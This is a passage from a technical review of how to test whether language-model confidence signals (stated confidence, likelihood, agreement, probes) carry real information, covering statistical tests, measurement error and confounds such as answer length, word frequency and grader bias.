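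The same subtractions split McFadden values into unique and shared parts. Kumaran did this twice on the same answers, once to predict correctness and once to predict abstention. *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (Boubnovski Martell, Stoisser and colleagues, 2026) applies the likelihood-ratio test to each of three signals given the other two. In one setting, stated confidence predicted correctness well by itself but added little to the other two signals.

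Many papers instead report the gain in AUROC, which is easier to interpret, and test it with DeLong's test. *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning* explains that this test divides the difference between two AUROCs by its estimated standard error and treats the result as normally distributed. The test can give badly wrong results for nested models. *One statistical test is sufficient for assessing new predictive markers* (Vickers, Cronin and Begg, 2011) notes that medical studies often found a new marker significant in a regression but not in an AUROC comparison. One study of prostate cancer reported *p* = 0.001 for body mass index in the regression and *p* = 0.6 for the rise in AUROC from 0.718 to 0.725.

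Vickers and colleagues simulated 2,000 studies of 500 patients for each of several conditions. When the new marker was useless, the likelihood-ratio test gave a false positive in about the intended 5% of studies, while the DeLong test did so in at most 0.6%. The DeLong test's caution also made it more likely to miss a real marker. In one condition with a weak but real marker, it detected the marker in 10% of studies, compared with 60% for the likelihood-ratio test.

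A useless marker gets a weight close to zero, so the two nested models rank the patients almost identically. The difference in AUROC is then not normally distributed, although the test assumes it is. In *On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers*, Chen, Samuelson and colleagues (2013) attributed the problem to how Vickers and colleagues had used the test. The test is designed to compare two fixed models on new data, but Vickers and colleagues' simulation fitted and tested the models on the same patients. When Chen and colleagues simulated the scores of two fixed, equally good models, the test's false-positive rate was close to 5%.

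They also found that the likelihood-ratio test is unreliable in small samples. When they tested a useless sixteenth marker, the test gave false positives 10% of the time with 90 cases and 5.5% of the time with 960. This matters for confidence studies that have only 100 or 200 questions and many baseline signals. The likelihood-ratio test checks whether B contains any extra information that the regression could use, while an AUROC comparison on new data checks whether the fitted combination ranks answers better. A sensible compromise, which Vickers and colleagues recommend, is to use a single test for the added signal and report the held-out gain in AUROC to describe how much it helps.

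### Residuals and conditional probing

A researcher can subtract from signal B what signal A predicts, instead of adding B to a regression model that contains A. Regressing B on A gives a predicted value of B for each answer, and the residual is the actual value minus the predicted one. If an answer's likelihood predicts a stated confidence of 80% and the language model states 60%, the residual is −20 points.

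In linear regression, the squared correlation between this residual and the outcome equals B's unique part. In the example with R² values of 0.30, 0.10 and 0.34, B's residual has a correlation of 0.20 with the outcome, and 0.20² is 0.04. A partial correlation also removes A from the outcome. It is higher, at 0.24, because the 0.04 is measured against only the 70% of the variance that A leaves unexplained. The two figures are therefore not directly comparable across papers.

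A researcher can test the same residual against several outcomes. Kumaran used residuals this way to compare two accounts of stated confidence. If stated confidence is just a noisy reading of the evidence behind the token probabilities, the residual should be noise and predict neither correctness nor abstention. If it also reflects a separate inclination to stand by the answer, the residual should predict abstention but not correctness. The comparison depends on how well the token probabilities measure the evidence, because the regression can subtract only what they capture.

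Conditional probing applies the same logic to activations. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) proposed it as an improvement on the common practice of training one probe on the activations and another on a baseline, then subtracting the baseline's score from the activations' score. If A is the baseline and B is the activations, that practice gives 0.10 − 0.30 = −0.20, which makes the activations look worthless. Conditional probing instead trains one probe on the baseline and activations together, and another on the baseline with zeros in place of the activations. The difference is 0.34 − 0.30 = 0.04, which measures what the activations add to the baseline without penalizing them for lacking information the baseline already has.

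Hewitt and colleagues tested conditional probing by predicting each word's part of speech, with the word's identity as the baseline. In ELMo, an early language model, simple subtraction suggested that the lower of two layers held 0.20 bits of information beyond the baseline and the upper one 0.16. With conditional probing, the figures were 0.22 and 0.20. Half of the apparent gap between the layers arose because the upper layer had lost information about the word's identity, which the baseline supplies anyway.

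They measure information relative to a family of probes *V*, such as all linear classifiers. The added information is

H<sub>V</sub>(*Y* | baseline) − H<sub>V</sub>(*Y* | baseline, activations),

where H<sub>V</sub> is the average of −log *p* for the true label under the best probe in the family. In the logistic example above, a log-likelihood gain of 10 over 1,000 answers corresponds to 0.010 nats, or 0.014 bits, per answer, provided that it holds up on new data.

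The restriction to a family of probes is essential because a language model computes its activations from the text, so they contain no information that the text lacks. They can, however, make that information easier for a simple probe to extract. A positive result from conditional probing means that the activations make correctness easier to predict for this kind of probe than the baseline does. The gain could be larger or smaller with a more flexible probe.

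### Measurement error in the baseline

All of these methods share a serious weakness, which a numerical example shows. Suppose fluency has a correlation of 0.6 with correctness, so a perfect measure of fluency would have an R² of 0.36. Suppose also that likelihood and stated confidence are each fluency plus independent noise, with a reliability of 0.5, meaning that half of each signal's variance comes from fluency and half from noise. In this example, stated confidence contains no judgment of the answer.

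Noise in a signal multiplies its correlations by the square root of its reliability. Each signal therefore correlates 0.6 × √0.5 = 0.424 with correctness and has an R² of 0.18. The two signals correlate √0.5 × √0.5 = 0.5 with each other. Each signal's regression weight is (0.424 − 0.424 × 0.5) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.283, and the R² for the two signals together is 2 × 0.283 × 0.424 = 0.24.

Adding stated confidence to likelihood thus raises R² from 0.18 to 0.24, even though stated confidence carries no information beyond fluency. The prediction improves because two noisy measurements of fluency are more accurate together than one alone. Regressing stated confidence on likelihood and using the residual does not avoid the problem. The residual still has a correlation of 0.24 with correctness, because likelihood is too noisy to remove all the fluency from stated confidence.

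The size of the error depends on how well the baseline measures fluency. The table keeps everything else in the example the same.

| Reliability of likelihood | R², likelihood alone | R², both signals | Apparent unique part of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.108 | 0.212 | 0.104 |
| 0.5 | 0.180 | 0.240 | 0.060 |
| 0.8 | 0.288 | 0.300 | 0.012 |
| 0.9 | 0.324 | 0.327 | 0.003 |
| 1.0 | 0.360 | 0.360 | 0.000 |

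Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, show how common this mistake can be. In one of their simulations, hot weather increases both ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools. Controlling for recorded temperature removes the link between sales and deaths (partial correlation −0.02). Controlling instead for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which have a reliability of 0.4, leaves a partial correlation of 0.33. In 92% of 10,000 repetitions with 120 observations each, controlling for the ratings led to the false conclusion that ice cream sales predict deaths.

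Larger samples make the problem worse, because the spurious contribution stays the same size while the test becomes more sensitive. In the fluency example, 1,000 answers would give stated confidence an expected *t*-value of about 9. Westfall and Yarkoni also consider researchers who conclude that two measures reflect different things because each is significant when controlling for the other. If both measures actually reflect the same thing, researchers with 300 observations, a true correlation of 0.5 with the outcome and a respectable reliability of 0.8 would wrongly reach that conclusion more than 65% of the time. A study might use similar reasoning to infer that stated confidence captures something beyond fluency.

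The recommended remedy is structural equation modelling, which estimates the relations between the underlying quantities instead of between the noisy measurements. With two signals, the core of the correction can be done by hand, by dividing each correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. In the example, the corrected correlation between likelihood and stated confidence is 0.5 / 0.5 = 1, so they measure the same thing and stated confidence adds nothing. If the observed correlation between them had been only 0.3, the corrected one would be 0.6, and adding stated confidence would raise the corrected R² from 0.36 to 0.45. The observed gains in R² are similar in the two cases, 0.06 and 0.10, but the corrected gains are 0 and 0.09.

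When the reliability is unknown, Westfall and Yarkoni suggest repeating the analysis for a range of assumed values to see where the conclusion changes. For two signals, the formula for the weights gives the turning point directly. The unique contribution of B disappears if the reliability of A is

r<sub>AY</sub> × r<sub>AB</sub> / r<sub>BY</sub>.

In this section's opening example, where B's unique part was 0.04, the correlations are 0.55, 0.22 and 0.32, so the turning point is 0.38. Noise alone would explain B's contribution only if A were quite unreliable. In the fluency example, the turning point is 0.5, which equals the baseline's reliability.

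Noise in a likelihood score includes anything that changes the score without changing the quantity of interest, such as the choice of prompt or wording. Kim and Kang found that changing only the prompt can make likelihood a much better predictor of correctness for the same answers. Rerunning the model on the same prompt and text would not reveal this effect, because the token probabilities are practically the same every time.

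Agreement has sampling noise as well. Suppose the true rate at which samples match the answer averages 0.7 across questions, with a standard deviation of 0.25. An estimate from five samples then has a reliability of only 0.68, compared with 0.89 for 20 samples. If a study uses few samples for its agreement baseline, any other signal of agreement can appear to add new information.

Stated confidence varies too. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) used equivalent prompts to ask two models again about the same fixed answers to 100 trivia questions. Stated confidence moved by 0.043 to 0.084 on average, and for 4% to 9% of the answers it crossed a threshold of 0.8. Shifts this small could still mean low reliability if most scores lie close together. A correlation is more informative. Kumaran and colleagues report a correlation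 of 0.63 between two runs with differently arranged prompts. If both runs were equally reliable and their errors were independent, 0.63 would be the reliability of a single rating.

Averaging repeated readings helps by making a signal more reliable. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the mean of *k* readings with reliability α has a reliability of *k*α / (1 + (*k* − 1)α), so four readings with reliability 0.5 give 0.8. But averaging only the signal under study increases its spurious contribution. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right? (2026)* measures stated confidence as the mean of ten ratings, which is reasonable if the aim is to predict correctness. In the fluency example, averaging ten ratings but leaving likelihood as a single reading would increase the spurious contribution from 0.06 to 0.15.

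### Other sources of false results

A baseline that is too simple can also make a second signal seem to add information when it doesn't. Suppose that likelihood is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that accuracy is 30% when likelihood is below 0.5 and 80% when it is above. The model states 20% confidence in the first range and 90% in the second, so its stated confidence depends on likelihood alone. A linear regression of correctness on likelihood cannot reproduce the jump and has an R² of 0.19. Adding stated confidence raises the R² to 0.25, but this gain disappears if the baseline allows the effect of likelihood to curve or jump. Leaving an entire signal out of the baseline can inflate the gain in a similar way. Kumaran and colleagues used six summaries of the token probabilities as their baseline, including the mean and the minimum, but no measure of agreement and no non-linear terms.

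Activations create a different imbalance, because a hidden state has thousands of numbers and Kumaran and colleagues had 3,000 questions. With so many features, a regression can fit its training data almost perfectly, so they used held-out predictions and ridge regression, which penalises large weights. They applied the same penalty to the activations and to the six summaries. This can distort the difference, because a shared penalty can, depending on its strength, shrink the few useful summaries too much or restrain the thousands of activation features too little. Choosing a separate penalty for each set, using only training data, avoids this problem.

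Boubnovski Martell and colleagues used cross-validation to turn each group of features into one score, then entered the scores in a second cross-validated regression. The same procedure would allow a fair comparison of activations and likelihood, but it would not show what information the activations contain. A probe with thousands of inputs may just recover fluency more accurately than six likelihood summaries do, which is again a problem of measurement error in the baseline. Reporting the best of many layers also biases the result upward unless the researcher chose the layer on separate data.

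Standard tests also assume that observations are independent. Copying every row of a dataset doubles the likelihood-ratio statistic without adding any evidence, and sampling ten answers to each question has a similar but smaller effect. If answers to the same question correlate at 0.5, then 10,000 answers to 1,000 questions carry roughly as much information as 10,000 / (1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 1,800, independent ones. All answers to a question should also go in the same fold to prevent leakage, because a probe trained on some of them may recognise the question in the test data. Results pooled across models and datasets may not be independent either. Kumaran had 46 results for stated confidence from only eight models, and used a mixed-effects regression to allow for similarities between results from the same model.

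Stated confidence often takes only a few values. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, found that Qwen3-32B gave eight different values across a whole set of film-review sentences, and more than half of its ratings were 95%. In one test by Kumaran, over 98% of Gemma 4's numeric ratings were 100. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence (2026)* reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters give near-maximum ratings more than 90% of the time.

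AUROC counts a tie between a correct and a wrong answer as half a success. If 90% of the correct answers and 90% of the wrong ones get the same rating, 81% of the pairs are ties, so AUROC cannot exceed 0.595 even if the remaining ratings separate correct from wrong answers perfectly. A low unique contribution may therefore reflect the rating scale rather than a lack of information in the model. Coarse ratings in the baseline make the contribution of other signals look too large, because rounding acts like noise and leaves more for those signals to explain.

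When a confidence signal produces many ties, its ranking can depend on how its curve is drawn. Merdjanovska and colleagues plotted accuracy against the share of answers rejected for low confidence, and compared methods by the area under the curve. Agreement among four samples takes so few values that its curve has only a handful of points. With straight lines between the points, its area was 0.808, the best of five methods. Steps are correct because no thresholds exist between the points, and they reduced the area to 0.683, the worst of the five. The area for token probability was 0.723 either way.

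One remedy for coarse ratings is to weight each possible digit by its probability. If the tens digit is 9 with probability 0.7 and 8 with probability 0.3, and the units digit is 5, the score is 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 80 + 5 = 92, not 95. On the film reviews, this produced 630 distinct values instead of eight. Average AUROC over four datasets rose only from 0.661 to 0.670, so ties did not cause most of the ratings' weakness. The method requires access to token probabilities and treats the two digits as independent.

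The choice of target can also largely determine the result. Kumaran and colleagues trained probes for both correctness and stated confidence, but used only stated confidence as the target in their variance partitioning. Since the model computes its rating from its activations, some of them must predict it well. If the activations explain a large share of the variance that token probabilities do not, this shows that token probabilities do not fully account for the rating, but not that the remainder reflects answer quality. A habit of giving low ratings to questions about sport would also contribute to that share. The activations also came from the run that produced the rating, whereas the token probabilities came from the earlier run that produced the answer, so any quirk of the rating prompt could improve predictions from the activations but not from the token probabilities.

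### A procedure

The following steps test whether stated confidence adds to likelihood and agreement. With small changes they also work for probed confidence.

1. Choose the outcome, collect one answer per question and keep those answers fixed. Check a sample of the correctness labels by hand.

2. Measure every signal at least twice. For stated confidence, ask about the same answer with two or more equivalent prompts. For likelihood, compute the probability of the same answer after two or more prompts that specify the same form of reply. For agreement, draw two separate batches of samples. The correlation between two readings of a signal estimates the reliability of one reading, as long as their errors are independent.

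3. Average the readings of each signal, and calculate the reliability of the average with the Spearman–Brown formula. If a baseline signal is still below about 0.9, take more readings. Even at 0.9, a large sample can make a spurious contribution significant.

4. Build the strongest baseline available. Besides likelihood and agreement it should include the minimum token probability, answer length and a measure of question difficulty, such as how many other models get the question wrong. Allow curved effects.

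5. Divide the data by question, and make all choices about penalties, layers and curves within the training part. Fit the baseline, stated confidence and the two together. Then calculate the unique and shared parts on the held-out questions.

6. Test the added signal once, with a likelihood-ratio test if the sample is large compared with the number of signals. Report the held-out gains in R² and AUROC with intervals obtained by resampling whole questions.

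7. Repeat the analysis with a correction for reliability, using the estimates from step 2 and a range of lower values. State the reliability at which the unique contribution disappears.

8. Run two controls. Shuffle the stated confidence across questions, which should reduce its contribution to about zero. Then go back to a baseline with a single reading of likelihood, and add either a second reading of likelihood or a single rating of stated confidence. In the fluency example, both additions raise R² from 0.18 to 0.24. Stated confidence has to beat the second reading by a clear margin, at similar reliability, before its gain counts as evidence of anything beyond fluency.

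## Length, word frequency and wording as confounds

A confidence signal may predict correctness only because a third variable, called a confound, affects both. For example, long answers have low likelihoods, and on many tasks they are also wrong more often. On those tasks, a signal that reflects only length will rank answers better than chance, even though it doesn't measure the quality of their content. Rare words and unusual phrasing can have the same effect. Researchers can count tokens exactly, so with length they avoid the measurement error that makes fluency hard to subtract. It is less clear when they should subtract length, because it sometimes carries real information about errors.

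### Why likelihood depends on length

Product likelihood falls with every extra token. Length normalisation removes this effect only if tokens are equally predictable throughout an answer, but the first few tokens usually determine what the answer is and how it begins, which makes much of the rest easy to predict.

Suppose the opening choice contributes 2 nats of surprise (−log *p*) and every token adds another 0.1. An answer of *N* tokens then has a total surprise of 2 + 0.1*N*, or 0.1 + 2/*N* per token.

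| Length | Total surprise | Product likelihood | Surprise per token | Length-normalised likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens | 2.5 | 0.082 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| 50 tokens | 7.0 | 0.0009 | 0.14 | 0.87 |

The model's confidence in the content is the same in both rows, but product likelihood is higher for the short answer and normalised likelihood is higher for the long one.

Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, found this reversal in real outputs. With Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, uncertainty based on product likelihood rose with length, while perplexity and mean token entropy fell. On one set of Czech–English translations, the regression slopes were 0.47 for product likelihood, −0.07 for perplexity and −0.08 for mean token entropy, so normalising by length reversed the trend and made it smaller but did not remove it.

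Such trends could still arise because long answers differ in content from short ones. *U-Space* (2026) tests this by keeping the question and answer fixed and lengthening the reasoning between them, without adding anything that should change the model's certainty. The uncertainty scores still changed, and scores that combine tokens differently drifted in opposite directions.

### When the grader shares the bias

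Length can also affect the correctness label. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) shows that a bias shared by the confidence score and the grader distorts evaluation more than ordinary grading errors do.

In a hypothetical set of 100 answers, half are short, half are long, and 30% of each half are wrong. Length is then unrelated to correctness, so its true AUROC is 0.5. The grader is accurate on short answers but mistakes some correct long answers for errors, so it marks 50% of the long ones as wrong.

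| | Marked correct | Marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 35 | 15 |
| Long answers | 25 | 25 |

When shortness is the confidence score, the AUROC compares each of the 60 answers marked correct with each of the 40 marked wrong, which gives 2,400 pairs. In 35 × 25 = 875 pairs, the answer marked correct is short and the other is long. In another 35 × 15 + 25 × 25 = 1,150, both answers have the same length, and each tie counts as half. The AUROC is (875 + 575) / 2,400 = 0.60, and the whole gain over 0.5 comes from the grader's mistakes. A score that favoured long answers would be equally uninformative but would get 0.40.

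Grading errors are less harmful if they are unrelated to the confidence score. Let *a* be the share of answers marked correct that really are correct, and *b* the share of answers marked wrong that really are wrong. Santilli and colleagues' derivation then simplifies to

measured AUROC − 0.5 = (true AUROC − 0.5) × (*a* + *b* − 1).

Every signal's AUROC moves towards 0.5 by the same factor, so the signals keep their order as long as *a* + *b* exceeds 1. In the example, the grader wrongly rejects ten correct answers, so *a* is 1 and *b* is 30/40 = 0.75. If it had picked those ten at random, length would have scored its true AUROC of 0.5. With the biased grader, a signal that has a true AUROC of 0.62 and no connection to length scores 0.59. It therefore ranks below length, even though length doesn't predict correctness here.

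Graders based on word overlap are prone to this bias. ROUGE-L, a common one, finds the longest sequence of words that the answer and the reference share in the same order. Precision is the length of that sequence divided by the length of the answer, and recall is its length divided by the length of the reference. The usual version reports F1, the harmonic mean of the two. If the reference is "Paris", the reply "It is Paris" has a precision of 1/3, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.50. "The capital of France is Paris" has a precision of 1/6, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.29, so a cut-off of 0.3 would count it as an error.

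Santilli and colleagues compared seven graders using eight uncertainty methods, four models and four question sets. Answer length alone competed well with the other methods under most graders based on word overlap or text embeddings, but it ranked last under graders that use a language model. The language-model graders also agreed best with human judgments of 450 answers, each labelled by four people.

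These human labels cover answers from only one model, Qwen2.5-7B, and one of the graders was a larger model of the same family. We therefore cannot tell from this check whether that grader is biased towards its own family's style. ROUGE-L recall is an alternative that does not depend on the answer's length, but a model can still score well by listing several wrong answers along with the right one.

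A probe trained on labels from a grader that penalises length may also learn to predict the grader's mistakes, and it will look most accurate when the same grader evaluates it. In Santilli and colleagues' comparison, the relative performance of probes, product likelihood and perplexity varied greatly with the grader.

### Plain length as a detector

In *The Illusion of Progress*, Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025) compared simple length scores with elaborate hallucination detectors. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on three sets of factual questions, gave each model five examples of the expected format, and had GPT-4o mini label the answers. The table shows AUROCs for correctness, averaged over the three question sets. The Eigenscore detector measures how much activations vary across repeated answers.

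| Score | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Length of one answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Mean length of repeated answers | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Variation in length among repeated answers | 0.751 | 0.610 |
| Perplexity | 0.784 | 0.635 |
| Eigenscore | 0.747 | 0.694 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 |

Semantic entropy beat the best length score for each model by only about 0.02, and on Mistral's answers perplexity did worse than counting tokens. Eigenscore's correlation with length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral, so it may have measured little besides length. Semantic entropy correlated less strongly, at 0.44 and 0.63. Perplexity's correlation with length was 0.84 for one model and −0.42 for the other, so the direction of a length bias can change between models.

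A word-overlap grader cannot explain these results, because the labels came from a language model. The results also seem to conflict with Santilli and colleagues' finding that length ranked last under language-model graders. However, Santilli and colleagues asked for a single brief sentence, which leaves less room for length to vary. Janiak and colleagues also counted refusals as hallucinations. When examples have taught the model to reply in a few words, a refusal with an explanation is unusually long, so token count may partly detect refusals instead of false claims.

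Grading answers by word overlap made the confounding much worse. For Mistral on real search queries, without examples in the prompt, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.852 with labels from ROUGE and 0.584 with labels from the language model grader. In another test, the researchers duplicated sentences in Mistral's answers, which added length but no content. After four repetitions, the AUROC under ROUGE rose from 0.852 to 0.964.

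### Subtracting length

Vashurin and colleagues' remedy, UNCERTAINTY-LINE, is the residual method described earlier, with length as the baseline. For an answer of *N* tokens with an uncertainty score *u*, a straight-line fit gives

*u*<sub>corrected</sub> = *u* − (α*N* + β).

This needs no correctness labels. It suits tasks such as translation, where the length of the output mostly depends on the length of the source text. Where quality really does change with length, the researchers fit a second line to labelled examples, predicting quality as δ*N* + γ, and subtract that as well:

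*u*<sub>corrected</sub> = *u* − (α*N* + β) − (δ*N* + γ).

If long answers tend to be worse, δ is negative and the second subtraction raises their uncertainty again. The two lines must be on comparable scales, or one will dominate the other.

They evaluated the scores by withholding the most uncertain outputs first and measuring how much the average quality of the rest improved. The prediction–rejection ratio puts this improvement on a scale where 0 is no better than withholding at random and 1 matches a perfect ordering. The table shows the average change in this ratio after correction, with translation quality measured by COMET.

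| Score | Translation | Summaries | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product likelihood | +0.09 | +0.03 | 0.00 |
| Perplexity | +0.05 | +0.01 | +0.09 |
| Mean token entropy | +0.08 | +0.01 | +0.08 |
| Similarity of repeated samples | 0.00 | +0.03 | 0.00 |

In the arithmetic column, longer solutions were less accurate. Product likelihood already gives them higher uncertainty, so correcting it brought no improvement. Perplexity gave them lower uncertainty, and the correction reversed that trend. The resulting improvement does not show that perplexity became a purer measure of doubt, because the second line adds length back as a predictor of errors.

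For translation, the method assumes that quality does not depend on length. Vashurin and colleagues describe the trends in quality as mostly insignificant, but in their results 45 of the 72 slopes have a *p*-value below 0.05. Most of these slopes are small, and some conflict. For Llama's translations of the 2019 Russian–English data, COMET scores fell slightly with length, while scores from XCOMET, a related metric, rose. Both metrics scored the same translations, so at least one of them has a length bias.

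A straight line also fits some scores better than others. In the earlier numerical example, total surprise is exactly linear in *N*, but surprise per token follows the curve 0.1 + 2/*N*, so subtracting a line would leave part of the length effect. The researchers acknowledge that a line may not be enough for tasks such as multi-step reasoning.

### Length as real information

Length can predict errors even with a perfect grader. A longer text has more chances to contain an error. If each sentence has an independent 5% chance of containing an unsupported claim, 23% of five-sentence answers and 64% of twenty-sentence answers will contain at least one. Hard questions also often need longer solutions. Janiak and colleagues suggest that early mistakes lead to further mistakes and to more text supporting them.

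These are all good reasons to use length in a system meant to catch errors. They are not evidence of an answer-quality judgment, because anyone can count the tokens without reading the answer. A study of what a signal adds should therefore include length in the baseline.

The case for keeping length is strongest for reasoning models, which write out a long reasoning trace before they answer. On the four benchmarks in *U-Space*, the median trace was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long for wrong answers as for right ones, although the two distributions overlapped substantially. *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models* (Devic, Peale and colleagues, 2025) tested four reasoning models with 32 billion parameters on ten question sets. On average, trace length predicted correctness with an AUROC within 0.02 to 0.03 of that of stated confidence.

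Stated confidence and trace length did not simply duplicate each other. When the researchers standardised the two signals and added them together, the sum outperformed either one alone in 110 of 120 combinations of model, prompt and question set. Accuracy also varied with trace length at a given level of stated confidence, so stated confidence left out some of the information about errors that a token count supplies. These results do not establish that stated confidence contains a judgment that length lacks, because two noisy measures of difficulty also predict better together.

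Devic and colleagues examined two reasons why the signal might be spurious. One is the training method. GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning for reasoning models, divides the reward signal for each response by the response's length. A long wrong answer therefore receives a weaker penalty per token than a short one, which could teach models to make their wrong answers longer. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO, a variant that omits the division. The average AUROC of trace length rose from 0.558 to 0.585 with GRPO and to 0.591 with Dr. GRPO, so the division is not necessary for the effect. Both gains are small, though, and nearly half of the gain with Dr. GRPO comes from TriviaQA, one of the ten question sets.

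The other possible reason is question difficulty. On 10,000 mathematics questions that GPT-4o had sorted by difficulty, trace length still ranked answers better than chance within each level. But questions that GPT-4o put in the same level may differ in difficulty for the model answering them. Stratifying by a noisy measure of difficulty removes only part of the confound, as does controlling for a noisy measure of fluency.

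Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, disputes Devic and colleagues' claim that reasoning training creates the signal. Across eight models answering competition mathematics questions, the AUROC of length ranged from 0.838 to 0.929, averaging 0.872 for models in reasoning mode and 0.878 for the others. Gemma 3 27B, which has had no reasoning training, had the highest value. Answer format mattered more, with AUROCs of 0.757 to 0.965 on open-ended mathematics and 0.521 to 0.798 on multiple-choice questions. Devic and colleagues used many question sets on which responses vary little in length, which may be why the signal looked weak in their models without reasoning training.

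Althoubi's grader compared only final answers with the reference, so the length of the reasoning could not directly affect the label. Length could still be linked to the label indirectly, because the grader marked responses wrong when it could not match them to one of the options, and such responses tended to be long. Althoubi acknowledges that this inflates the multiple-choice figures, especially for the Gemma models.

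The same study shows that length can explain why words of doubt seem to predict errors, since long traces contain more of every common word. Counting expressions such as "maybe", "wait" and "perhaps" in the output of Qwen3-8B gave an AUROC of 0.807, which fell to 0.474 after Althoubi subtracted the part that length predicts. Devic and colleagues had found that counting occurrences of the 50 tokens with the highest entropy worked about as well as trace length (0.738 against 0.728 for one model), and that the two measures had a median correlation above 0.8.

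Hedging may still carry a little information of its own. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) compares right and wrong traces using regressions that control for the problem, the model and the logarithm of length. On one set of reasoning problems, wrong traces had 0.44 more hedges per thousand characters than right ones (*p* < 0.001). On another set, the estimated difference was 0.82, but the standard error was as large as the estimate itself. Unlike Althoubi's residual, this analysis removes differences in difficulty between problems.

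Length also transfers poorly across benchmarks. For all eight models Althoubi tested, the AUROC of length was 0.079 to 0.220 lower on the four other benchmarks than on the one used to develop the signals. The AUROC of whole-sequence likelihood was higher on the other benchmarks for six of the eight models. A length threshold that works for arithmetic may therefore be useless for medical questions.

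### Word frequency and popularity

A correct answer can have a low likelihood just because its wording is rare, as with "Whirlpool bath" in Holtzman and colleagues' example. Similarly, "myocardial infarction" may score far below "heart attack", although they mean the same thing.

Rare names also complicate likelihood scores because the model often has to build them from several tokens, which can lower one score and raise another. A rare surname might have token probabilities of 0.20, 0.95, 0.98 and 0.99, since the first fragment nearly determines the rest. Its product likelihood is 0.18 and its length-normalised likelihood is 0.66. A common surname that needs only one token, also with a probability of 0.20, scores 0.20 on both measures. The model is about equally unsure of the two names, but normalisation makes the rare one look more than three times as likely.

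A model can give a common answer a high likelihood even when it has no information about the specific case. Asked where an obscure French painter was born, it might give "Paris" a probability of 0.3 because about 30% of the French painters in its training text were born there. This estimate is sensible and may even be well calibrated, but it would be the same for every obscure French painter, so it reflects the type of question rather than an assessment of this answer.

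The subject's popularity is a separate variable from the frequency of the words in the answer. Training data contains more about famous people than about obscure ones, and models tend to answer questions about famous people more accurately. Popularity therefore predicts correctness, but only by separating easy questions from hard ones. If a model gives high confidence whenever a name is famous, its ratings will rank answers well across a mixed set of questions, but they won't help to choose between Jefferson and Monroe, since both are famous.

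A subject's popularity may also affect which uncertainty signal looks better. Kim and Kang cite a 2024 comparison by Ni and colleagues in which token probabilities did better than stated confidence on less common questions. The result of an overall comparison can therefore depend on how many obscure subjects the question set contains.

Santilli and colleagues suggest in their appendix that rare words may also bias grading. An unusual word may both raise a model's uncertainty and reduce the answer's overlap with the reference, so that the grader wrongly marks the answer as an error. For example, if a grader rejects "myocardial infarction" because the reference is "heart attack", the answer's low likelihood seems to have correctly predicted an error. Santilli and colleagues leave testing this to future work, so the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence for length bias.

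### The wording and source of an answer

Stated confidence does not use token probabilities directly, but it can still depend on wording. Kim and Kang's main experiment varied the prompt in which they measured likelihood. They also tested how models rate supplied answers by placing an answer after "Guess:" and letting the model write only the probability that it was correct. They did not tell the model who had written the answer.

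TriviaQA lists several accepted forms of each answer. When the researchers supplied the standard form instead of the first listed alias, stated confidence rose by an average of 0.114, although both forms are correct. The rise was 0.152 where the two strings differed and almost zero where they were identical. The standard form matched the model's own correct answer in 77% of cases, compared with 18% for the alias, so confidence may have risen simply because the standard form was more often the one the model would have generated.

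Changing the content had a smaller effect. The standard correct answer received only 0.056 more confidence than a plausible wrong answer, which the researchers took from another model's reply to the same question. The two figures come from different sets of questions, because only TriviaQA lists aliases, so their ratio is only a rough guide. Content still had some effect, since answers of the wrong type, borrowed from other questions, received an average confidence of just 0.183.

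The correct answer received a higher rating than the plausible wrong one in 32% of pairs, a lower rating in 22% and the same rating in 46%. Counting ties as half, the success rate within a question was 0.55. In the main experiment, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.702 for the models' own answers across different questions. The two figures are not directly comparable because plausible wrong answers are hard cases by design. Still, the gap is in the direction one would expect if much of the rating's success came from separating easy questions from hard ones.

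The models also favoured their own wrong answers. On questions it had answered wrongly, a model gave its own answer 0.044 more confidence than another model's wrong answer, and about as much as the correct answer. When its own answer was correct but in a different form from the standard answer, it gave both about the same confidence. Confidence may therefore depend more on whether an answer matches what the model would have said than on whether it uses the standard spelling.

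Kim and Kang relate this pattern to research on language models as graders. Panickssery and colleagues found in 2024 that such graders give higher scores to their own outputs, and Wataoka and colleagues linked the preference to how familiar a text is to the grader, meaning how high its likelihood is. Language-model graders reduce the length problem, but they may introduce another shared bias if they favour text that a similar model finds predictable.

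The earlier example shows how large the effect could be if "short" and "long" are replaced with "familiar wording" and "unfamiliar wording" and the numbers stay the same. A likelihood score that reflected only familiarity would have an AUROC of 0.60 for the grader's labels and 0.5 for the truth. Stated confidence from the same model could benefit in the same way. Santilli and colleagues warn against using one model both to grade answers and to estimate their uncertainty, and recommend checking any language-model grader against human labels before applying it to a new task.

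### Controls

The simplest control is matching, in which a researcher compares only answers of similar length, or sorts the answers into length groups and computes the AUROC within each one. In the benchmark by Agnimo and colleagues, one model's hallucination rate rose from 0.27 to 0.85 with answer length. Token count had an overall AUROC of 0.75 but averaged only 0.54 to 0.57 within fifths of the length range. Matching requires no assumption about the shape of the relationship between length and correctness, but it becomes impractical with several confounds because few answers will be similar in length, word frequency and subject popularity.

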